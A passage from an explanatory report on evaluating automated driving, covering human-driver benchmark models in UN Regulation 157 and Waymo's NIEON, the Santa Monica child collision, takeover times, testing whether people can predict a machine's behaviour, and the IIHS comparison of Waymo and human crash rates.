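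Another weakness is that analysts decide by eye what a driver would have found surprising. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes calculating surprise instead, from a model that predicts what other road users will do. Timing would then start by the same rule for every event, but the accuracy of the starting point would depend on how well the model's predictions match what drivers expect.

### The drivers in UN Regulation 157

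UN Regulation 157 has two models of a competent and careful driver, the first of which has a fixed reaction time. Wang and colleagues explain that testers simulate this model in many versions of a scenario to see which collisions it avoids, then use the results as a guide to which collisions the automated car should avoid.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the models handle a cut-in, in which a vehicle moves in from the next lane. The first model does not respond to the other vehicle until that vehicle has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It brakes only if it would reach the other vehicle within two seconds at their current speeds, and it takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration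 of 7.6 m/s².

The fixed delay of 1.15 seconds is a problem when another car cuts in quickly. Consider a hypothetical car 1.8 metres wide cutting in from a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it has only just crossed the lane marking when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 metres into the model's lane.

The second model predicts the other vehicle's path and adjusts its braking to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when it predicts a problem and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

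Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a real driver had braked for a cut-in. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over.

| | First model (fixed reaction time) | Second model (anticipation) |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 events | 10 events |
| Braked earlier | 7 events | 28 events |
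| Did not brake | 4 events | None |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | None |

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision. The first model still collided in three of those 24, all involving vehicles that moved sideways quickly. The second model avoided every collision, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the second may be too careful.

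The sample included only near-crashes, but this probably explains little of why the real drivers avoided every collision, since only three of the 685 recorded cut-ins from which it was drawn were crashes. A more serious limitation is that it left out distracted drivers and those who steered instead of braking, so it represents attentive drivers well but not drivers in general. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were not an obviously expert group.

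A regulator who relied on the first model when approving a car could excuse it for a collision that an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided. The second might lead a regulator to demand more than a careful person can do and encourage manufacturers to build cars that brake whenever a vehicle in the next lane wobbles, which would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to the models and validating them against crashes and near-crashes.

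### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

The surprise-based formula sets the response time in NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Kusano and colleagues describe how the company used NIEON before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The engineers ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. In one, a pedestrian jumped out of the back of a double-parked lorry, and in another, a scooter rider suddenly left a crosswalk and entered the car's path.

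The tests count collisions and serious injury events. The collision count excludes cases in which the car is stationary or something hits only its rear. A serious injury event is one in which the estimated probability of a serious injury passes a threshold of 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians, and 1.5% for children.

To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The engineers can make the test harder by lowering the constant in the response-time formula (0.63 in the fit above), and they do so for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. They also check that each group has enough borderline cases for differences in reaction to affect the results. If a slower version of the model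 doesn't collide significantly more often than a faster one, they add scenarios.

The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't publish the number of collisions for either the software or the model, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Waymo (2022) reported that its software also avoided more collisions than NIEON did in separate simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes.

Two of the company's checks make the results more credible. It repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. Engineers also reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each of which followed a moment when a test driver had taken control on the road. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter, so the engineers added more. This suggests that even a carefully designed scenario library can miss many kinds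 of conflict.

The comparison is limited because the model tests how well a driver would get out of a situation that the car's own driving helps to create. In one case, a new version of Waymo's software braked earlier and harder for pedestrians, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions in one group, but Waymo judged it more cautious and kept it. Its earlier slowing also changed when the modelled driver began to react.

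In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulate a driver's whole manoeuvre, including the choice between braking and swerving, which NIEON does not cover. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, base their model on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

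The simulated driver can't measure distances directly. It estimates them from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast its image grows, and it can't detect very slow growth. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, at first favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Surprise accumulates as the situation departs from the simulated driver's preferred outcome. When surprise reaches a threshold, the simulated driver drops its plan and picks the best of a limited number of new ones. Moving its foot between the pedals then takes 0.2 seconds.

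Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, one where the car ahead brakes suddenly and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then applied it unchanged to a third, where a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out.

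This is better evidence than a fit to a single kind of conflict. But the model is still not a general model of a driver, because the researchers wrote in the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation and the other vehicle never reacts to the driver. Such a model is attractive to a regulator because it could make realistic mistakes, such as swerving the wrong way.

### The collision in Santa Monica

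On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV and was running across the street towards an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child stood up and walked to the pavement. Police reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

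The figures are plausible. If the car and the modelled driver both braked at 7 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds sooner would account for hitting the child at 6 mph rather than 14 mph. A machine that never looks away could well react that much faster than a person. The lower speed would also cut the energy of the impact by about four-fifths.

But both figures come from Waymo, and the press reports cite no independent reconstruction. Other researchers examined the model's method in peer review, but that doesn't mean they checked this simulation. Its result depends on where the child came into view, how hard the modelled driver braked and which response time Waymo chose.

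The larger problem is that the comparison appears to begin with the human driver already doing 17 mph. When it opened an investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that the collision happened within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that the regulator said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child, And Now The NHTSA Is Involved* (2026) argues that a human driver would have known to watch for children there and be wary of the SUV.

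A rough calculation shows how much approach speed matters. Suppose the modelled driver took 0.63 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s². To hit the child at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 mph, she must have had about 6.1 metres to react and brake. She could have stopped within that distance from 13 mph. If she took a full second to respond, the distance would have to be longer, but the speed from which she could have stopped in time rises only to just under 14 mph. On the first set of assumptions, the Waymo could have stopped in time from about 16 mph.

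These numbers depend on their assumptions, and a slower car would also have reached the SUV at a different moment. Even so, they show that a driver who approached 3 or 4 mph more slowly could have done better than the Waymo despite slower reactions. Whether a careful driver would have slowed that much is a matter of judgement. Plenty of parents drive past schools at 17 mph, but learner drivers are taught that a line of double-parked cars with children around them is a standard hazard. Waymo's claim is therefore reasonable evidence that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but it doesn't show whether the car drove as carefully as a person would have.

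NIEON does not address the second question because it was built to answer the first. An evaluator can cover the second by starting the comparison earlier, say ten seconds before the conflict, and letting the human-driver model set its own speed. Regulation 157's second model is overly cautious, but it is intended to include that part of good driving.

### When a person has to take over

The measurements so far concern a machine or a person driving alone. If a person supervises the machine or waits to take over, the system's response time includes that person's response time.

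Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take control from the automation, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster in urgent situations. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

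A driver can have a hand on the wheel before they are driving well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover before their steering became stable. A developer who reports a takeover time should therefore say what counts as having taken over.

To allow for slow drivers, Regulation 157 normally requires a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after it asks the driver to take over, before it begins to stop by itself. The slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that, but the car can still stop by itself if they don't respond. A Level 2 car relies on the driver to notice that something is wrong, often without any request to take over.

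Here a fast machine can be harder to supervise than a slow one. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s², needs 16.1 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the machine can start responding as late as 20.6 metres from the obstacle and still stop. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the machine hasn't braked and to apply the brakes herself has to start at 38.6 metres, which is 18 metres before the machine has to respond.

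Now suppose the machine usually brakes at the last safe moment. At 30 metres the supervisor has no reason to worry, because the machine never brakes that early. By the time its failure is noticeable, the car is less than 20 metres from the obstacle and will reach it in under 1.4 seconds. However attentive she is, she can't begin to brake before the impact. If she intervenes earlier, she will mostly interrupt a machine that was about to brake anyway, and after a few hundred interruptions she will probably stop intervening early.

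To avoid this problem, the machine should brake early and keep the time it saves by reacting quickly in reserve. If it always begins to brake by the time it is 38.6 metres from an obstacle, it needs to brake at only 2.9 m/s², and the supervisor can treat the absence of braking as a warning. However, it will also brake more often for obstacles that would have moved out of the way. A test of a supervised system should therefore measure how much time the person has left after the machine's failure first becomes noticeable, and compare this with the slower takeover times as well as the average.

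The same arithmetic applies to a weapon whose operator can only veto its attacks. In a hypothetical example, the weapon displays a target and fires five seconds later unless the operator cancels. If she needs three seconds to look at the display, understand it and press the button, she has two seconds left to decide whether the target, a vehicle with a welded cage, is an ambulance. If the weapon presents three targets at once, she doesn't have time to examine them all. A faster processor would give her more time only if the designers used the time saved to show her the target earlier.

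## Testing whether people can foretell what the machine will do

A supervisor can treat late braking as a warning only if she knows when the machine normally brakes. A pedestrian at a crossing and a commander who releases a weapon also act on predictions of what a machine will do. Testers can check these predictions the way meteorologists check forecasts, by recording them in advance and comparing them with what happens.

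### Who predicts, and what they predict

An engineer may be able to predict how often a machine will fail without anyone knowing when it will. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an autonomous coffee machine that succeeds 8 times out of 10 and leaves its users wondering about the other two.

To test predictability, it therefore isn't enough to name the observer. Testers also have to specify what the observer knows, what they predict and how far ahead. For example:

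| Who predicts | What they know | What they predict | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Test results and fleet logs | Number of needless stops in 10,000 trips | A month |
| Passenger | Route, weather and earlier rides | Whether the car will complete the trip safely | Half an hour |
| Pedestrian | The car's distance and movement | Whether it will yield | A few seconds |
| Commander | The weapon's target profile and the area | What it will attack | Minutes to hours |

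In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue that passengers in a self-driving car need to predict only whether it will get them to their destination safely, not every action it takes. That is much easier than predicting the car's exact path, which depends on what everyone else on the road does. A pedestrian has the harder task of predicting what the car will do next.

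The difficulty of a forecast also depends on when testers ask for it. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an experiment with pedestrians, a car approached from 80 metres away at 50 km/h. It either kept going or braked over 35 metres and stopped 4 metres short of the pedestrian. For the first three seconds, the car moved the same way in both cases. A forecast made after two seconds would mainly show what pedestrians expect of such cars, while one made after four seconds would also show whether they can detect braking. By then, the yielding car has slowed to about 40 km/h but is only 1.4 metres behind where it would have been without braking.

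### Recording and scoring the forecasts

A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose the scenes and decide what the observers will see of each one.
2. Ask each observer for a probability, such as a 90% chance that the car will yield, and record it before the outcome.
3. Run the scene and score the forecast.
4. Repeat the test with human drivers in the same scenes.

The most common score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

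B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and an observer who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In an invented example, observers say there is a 90% chance that a car will yield, and it yields in 150 of 200 runs. Their squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 each time it yields and 0.9² = 0.81 each time it doesn't, so their score is (150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81)/200 = 0.21. A forecast of 75% would have scored 0.1875, the best possible score for someone who gives the same forecast every time.

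The difference of 0.0225 comes from the observers' overconfidence, and testers could remove it by telling them how often the car yields. The remaining 0.1875 comes from not knowing which runs will be the exceptions. Suppose another observer notices that the car yields in 98 of 100 runs by day but only 52 of 100 at night. If she forecasts 98% by day and 52% at night, she scores 0.135. Her forecasts still average 75%, but she now distinguishes day runs from night runs.

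Scores for different machines can't be compared directly, because they also depend on how often each machine yields. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, if nothing distinguishes one case from another, the best possible score for an event with a 70% chance is 0.21. Our overconfident observers also scored 0.21, but for a car that yields 75% of the time.

The comparison with human drivers therefore requires both the observers' score and the best score for a constant forecast. Suppose human drivers yield in 180 of the same 200 scenes and observers again say 90%. The observers' score is 0.09, which is also the best for a constant forecast. Their score for the machine is 0.12 worse, with 0.0975 of the difference due to the machine being less consistent than the drivers and only 0.0225 due to observers misjudging it. Better information about the machine's overall record would close less than a fifth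 of the gap.

Brier scores are much less informative about rare failures. If a car fails to yield once in 10,000 encounters, an observer who always gives a 100% chance of yielding gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 without foreseeing the failure. An alternative is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the observer gave to what happened. Research on reaction times also uses −ln p to measure surprise. In the 200-run example, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.245 and the log loss from 0.65 to 1.16. A single wrong forecast of 100% makes the log loss infinite.

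Testers can also mix in many scenes in which they know the car fails, and measure how many of those failures observers predict. The share of failures in such a test doesn't measure how often the car fails on the road, so an engineer's forecast of that rate needs a separate check against miles driven.

### Repeating a run with small changes

A test that runs each scene once can miss abrupt changes in behaviour. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which software assigns an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame, then a 26% probability that it is a pedestrian and 67% that it is a road sign in the next. A person would see no difference between the frames. Testers can look for such flips by repeating a scene with small changes in position, light or timing.

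Testers should first repeat the scene with no changes. If the car yields in some identical runs and not in others, the cause is something they don't control, such as sensor noise or the moment a camera takes its image. If identical runs agree but a small change reverses the result, the car is close to a point where its decision changes.

A car either yields or doesn't, so its behaviour has to flip somewhere between a pedestrian at the kerb and one standing well back from it. The flip is not a defect in itself, but it matters whether people can tell where it will come. In the invented results below, two cars each approach a pedestrian 100 times.

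| Pedestrian's distance from the kerb | Car A yields | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.4 m | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.6 m | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.8 m | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1.0 m | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Both cars yield 55 times. An engineer who has the table can predict them about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.09 for car A and 0.08 for car B. A pedestrian who has never seen it will probably assume that a car is less likely to yield the further back she stands. The best forecasts that fit this assumption score 0.09 for car A but 0.19 for car B. Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in a stated group can achieve, so a car's unpredictability depends on who is predicting it. The engineer's group includes predictors that use any pattern, while the pedestrian's includes only those that use patterns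 that make sense to her.

Car B's results also suggest that its decision depends on something other than the pedestrian's distance, perhaps how her outline lines up with a lamp post behind her. Engineers can test this by moving the post. Until they find the cause, they have no good reason to trust the car at 0.5 metres, even though it yielded in nearly every run at 0.6. A car that yields in 20 of 20 runs could still fail to yield up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

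### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

Making small changes to a scene tests variations of what engineers have already thought of, but some failures occur in scenes that nobody has considered. The main standard for dealing with both kinds of scene is ISO 21448. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, as when a classifier mistakes a cyclist for a post. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 first appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.

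The standard distinguishes hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must explicitly evaluate and reduce the risk of each known scenario, considering how often it occurs and how severe the harm would be. For unknown scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The recommended methods include exploring real roads for new scenarios and long-term fleet testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

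Discovering a hazardous situation makes a self-driving car more predictable even before anyone fixes the problem. If engineers learn that the car fails to detect cyclists when low sun reflects off a wet road, its operator can keep it in the depot at those times.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) divides unknown scenarios into those with a factor that nobody has considered and those with an unknown combination of familiar factors, such as heavy rain, glare and a car that suddenly cuts in. An automated car might cope with each of these alone but fail when all three occur together.

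In scenario-based testing, engineers start with a general scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, and turn it into specific test cases by choosing values for speed, distance, light and other factors. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten factors with five values each give nearly 10 million cases. Developers therefore run most cases in simulation and use search methods to find failures faster. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) describes one such method, adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely ways a system could fail.

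A search can reveal failures that random testing would take years to find, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. If it finds 20 crashes in 1,000 simulated runs, that doesn't mean the car would crash in 2% of such situations on the road, because the search deliberately chose difficult ones. To estimate the failure rate, engineers have to weight each failure by how often its conditions occur in traffic. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it covers only the factors that engineers gave it.

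Testers can roughly estimate how likely the next dangerous moment is to have a cause they have not yet seen. Suppose they record 2,000 dangerous moments on real roads and sort them by cause, and 30 of the causes occur only once. The chance that the next dangerous moment will have a new cause is then about 30/2,000, or 1.5%, by a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The estimate assumes that the testers recognise dangerous moments when they occur and that the car continues to drive in the same conditions, so it could be badly wrong in a new city or a hard winter.

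### Why simulated sensors can mislead

Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planning software a correct list of objects. This tests the car's planning quickly, but it can't show when the car would fail to detect a pedestrian. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

Other simulators generate artificial images and echoes for the detection software. These are only as good as the simulators' models of light, weather and surfaces. *FogDrive*, for instance, assumed that fog does not affect its simulated radar.

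The timing of errors is also easy to get wrong in a simulation. Suppose a real detector misses a certain pedestrian in 10% of frames, and engineers make a simulated detector miss her at random in 10% of frames. The chance of five misses in a row is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the real detector misses her because she is wearing black in front of a dark hedge, a miss in one frame will probably continue into the next, and the chance of five in a row could be close to 1 in 10. Both detectors have the same accuracy per frame, but the car would almost always brake in time in the simulation and could hit her on the road.

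Engineers can test a simulator as they would a human observer, by recording its forecast for each scene, running the scene on a track and scoring the forecast. Waymo has done a check of this kind by comparing its simulator with track tests. The track scenes should cover both good and bad weather, and include some that engineers didn't use to build or adjust the simulator. Even if the simulator's forecasts match the track results in rain, they may still be wrong in snow.

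### Experiments with human observers

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, compared how well people predict a machine's and a human operator's success at the same task, landing a spaceship between two flags in a computer game. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds. They then watched the first 50–75% of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. They received no feedback, but a correct guess could earn them eight Swiss francs.

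The researchers adjusted the game so that the AI and human players performed equally well. One group of participants knew whether the AI or a human was flying, and the other did not. The table shows how often they guessed correctly.

| | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, operator known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, operator known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, operator unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
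| Failed landings, operator unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Participants predicted the human better in every row. The gap was much the same whether or not they knew who was flying, so prejudice about AI probably doesn't explain it. A more likely reason is that the AI flew differently. People usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then descended. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground between them, which would look like a failing landing to someone used to human ones.

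The results for failed landings are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a supervisor. Participants who knew that the AI was flying predicted only 54% of its failures, slightly better than chance. They also didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI than the human. When Kandul and colleagues asked participants how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same answer for both. A supervisor who didn't notice this difference would have no reason to ask for more training or a better display.

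The experiment has limits as evidence about cars. It tested one kind of AI in a game new to most participants, and they had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Real supervisors see outcomes every day, although failures are much rarer than in the game.

A small experiment suggests that seeing a preview of an autopilot's actions can help people predict them. In *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021), ten people watched a three-minute video of a simulated drive. Five saw the autopilot drive the car. The other five saw a car that appeared to be under manual control and a display of what the autopilot would have done. Everyone then marked when they thought the autopilot would change lanes in eight new five-second scenes. The preview group had an average weighted timing error of 0.67, compared with 1.09 for the group that watched the autopilot drive.

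The size of this benefit is very uncertain because each group had only five people. *AutoPreview* (2021), an account of the same experiment, reports that both groups generally agreed that the autopilot had an aggressive style. People can therefore form the same impression of a machine and still differ in how well they predict its next move, so asking passengers in a questionnaire whether they "understand" a car is no substitute for scoring their predictions.

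Not all virtual-reality experiments with pedestrians test whether people can predict what the car will do. In 22 of the 31 studies covered by *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), the car might or might not yield. In five others it slowed down in every trial, so a participant could have been right every time just by assuming it would slow.

A car may also change its behaviour in response to the person who is trying to predict it. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers met three kinds of automated car at a junction. One always yielded, one never did, and one decided case by case, using a neural network trained on human drivers. A driver could soon learn to predict the car that never yields, but that car ignores the right of way, so predictability alone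 doesn't make a car drive well. What the neural-network car does depends partly on what the driver does. Recordings can't capture this, so the people predicting the car's behaviour need to take part in the scene.

### Software that predicts failures

If people predict a machine's behaviour poorly, software may do it better. In a research programme they call "Predictable AI", Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues train a separate model, called an assessor, on a machine's past successes and failures. The assessor then estimates the machine's chance of success before it starts a new task.

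They illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's performance depends only on how winding the road is, and another's only on how foggy it is, so a simple assessor can predict which trips will go well. The performance of two others depends on both factors. The last two fail in patterns that neither factor explains in any simple way. An operator with a good assessor could run any of the first four only in the conditions where that car works well. This amounts to using measured failures to set the boundary of the operational design domain.

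The programme's evidence comes from simpler settings than roads. In a competition where AI agents searched a virtual arena for rewards, forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176, and adding three facts about the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, lowered it to 0.154. In another test, an assessor predicted when language models would fail to put untidy data into a standard format. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

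The latest major result is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Zhou and colleagues rated tasks on 18 scales of what they demand, such as knowledge or quantitative reasoning. An assessor used these ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would succeed. They report that the assessor's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, even for kinds of task absent from its training data.

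This may not work as well for vehicles. A language model can attempt thousands of questions in an afternoon and fail many of them, which provides plenty of data for training an assessor. Serious failures of a driverless car are rare, and a road scene changes while the car is acting. Developers would also need scales for the demands of driving, such as glare, hidden pedestrians and the number of people crossing. But an assessor could still be useful if it were trained on events more common than crashes, such as hard braking or requests for remote help. It could then warn an operator before a trip that is likely to go badly.

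### The objection that people are unpredictable too

Human drivers run red lights, turn without signalling and fall asleep, so it may seem unfair to demand that a machine be predictable. The spaceship experiment partly supports this objection. Its participants were wrong about the human pilot in roughly a third of cases, so requiring near-perfect forecasts of a machine would hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

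The usual reply is that we can understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, and we know how they usually fail. A pedestrian knows that a driver who is looking at a phone may not see her, because she has been distracted herself. She has no similar experience to help her foresee that a classifier may mistake her for a lamp post. Participants in the experiment had played the game themselves and most likely recognised the human pilot's way of landing. However, Kandul and colleagues compared only one pair of flying styles and didn't test this explanation separately.

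Reasoning from our own case also misleads us about machines. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to predict when an AI would answer questions correctly. Participants distrusted the AI after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor scored 0.15. Pedestrians may make a similar error. The virtual-reality review found that they relate an automated car's behaviour to their own or other people's and expect it to drive like a reasonable person.

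The objection is therefore a good reason to use human predictability as the benchmark, as Kandul and colleagues propose, but not to drop the requirement. If observers predict the machine as well as they predict human drivers in the same scenes, people around it are no worse off in this respect. If they predict it less well, the developer can make it behave more like a careful driver, give people better information or restrict where it operates.

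Machines may be easier to predict than human drivers in one respect, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. What a pedestrian learns from one car would then apply to the rest, whereas human drivers have different habits. But if an update makes the cars yield later, her experience will mislead her, so testers should repeat the forecasts after every update that changes how the car behaves around people.

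## Comparing crash records with those of human drivers

Once a fleet has driven far enough on public roads, an evaluator can count its crashes, divide by the distance and compare the result with the human rate. But companies and human drivers report different events. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and until June 2025 this included almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that scraped its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human crash rates come from police records, which miss more than half of all crashes and about a third of those that injure someone.

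### How the IIHS study counted crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tried to make the two records comparable. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 in three steps:

1. They removed duplicates, since companies often filed several reports on one crash. This cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
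2. They excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had too little description to classify, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

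A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, the crash usually wasn't reportable. The researchers judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable, and they included all 79 uncertain crashes in the reportable count.

That left 159 crashes. Waymo cars were involved in 89, and in 64 of those crashes, the car had no human driver. Cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, were involved in 50. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

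For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years in Arizona, California and Texas. They left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Both rates count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This count is easily confused with the number of crashes. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

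### The result and its margin of error

Waymo's vehicles had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

A count of 64 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 64 is 8, so a 95% confidence interval is about 64 ± 1.96 × 8, or 48 to 80 crashes. An exact calculation gives 49 to 82, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The human rate is based on so many crashes that chance hardly affects it. Teoh and colleagues put the ratio of the two rates between 0.25 and 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 60% to 75% lower.

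The same calculation for each city shows how much weaker the evidence becomes when the miles are divided up.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.0–2.3) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.4–2.5) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
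| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.4–13) | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is almost no evidence of whether Waymo drives worse there, because with one fewer crash its rate would have been about half the human rate.

Waymo and human drivers also split their miles differently between the cities, which can distort a combined rate but makes little difference here. If human drivers had driven Waymo's mileage in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

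### What the interval leaves out

The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in how the researchers classified crashes, and the result depends heavily on that classification. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample. Counting all of them gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases gives a rate of 0.5.

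Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they classed as "no", or nearly half. This is unlikely, because the study found that the federal reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the "no" cases across all companies, compared with 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still more than 40% below the human rate.

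Under-reporting by human drivers probably biases the comparison against Waymo. The researchers included Waymo's crashes if a reasonable person would have reported them, but human drivers don't always report such crashes, sometimes because they want to protect their insurance premiums.

Differences in the mix of roads are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes (48%) happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Police records give no speed limit for another 24% of the human crashes. The gap is probably due more to where robotaxis drive than to their driving. This difference in roads could bias the comparison either way, because busy city streets may produce more minor collisions per mile, while crashes on fast roads cause worse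 injuries.

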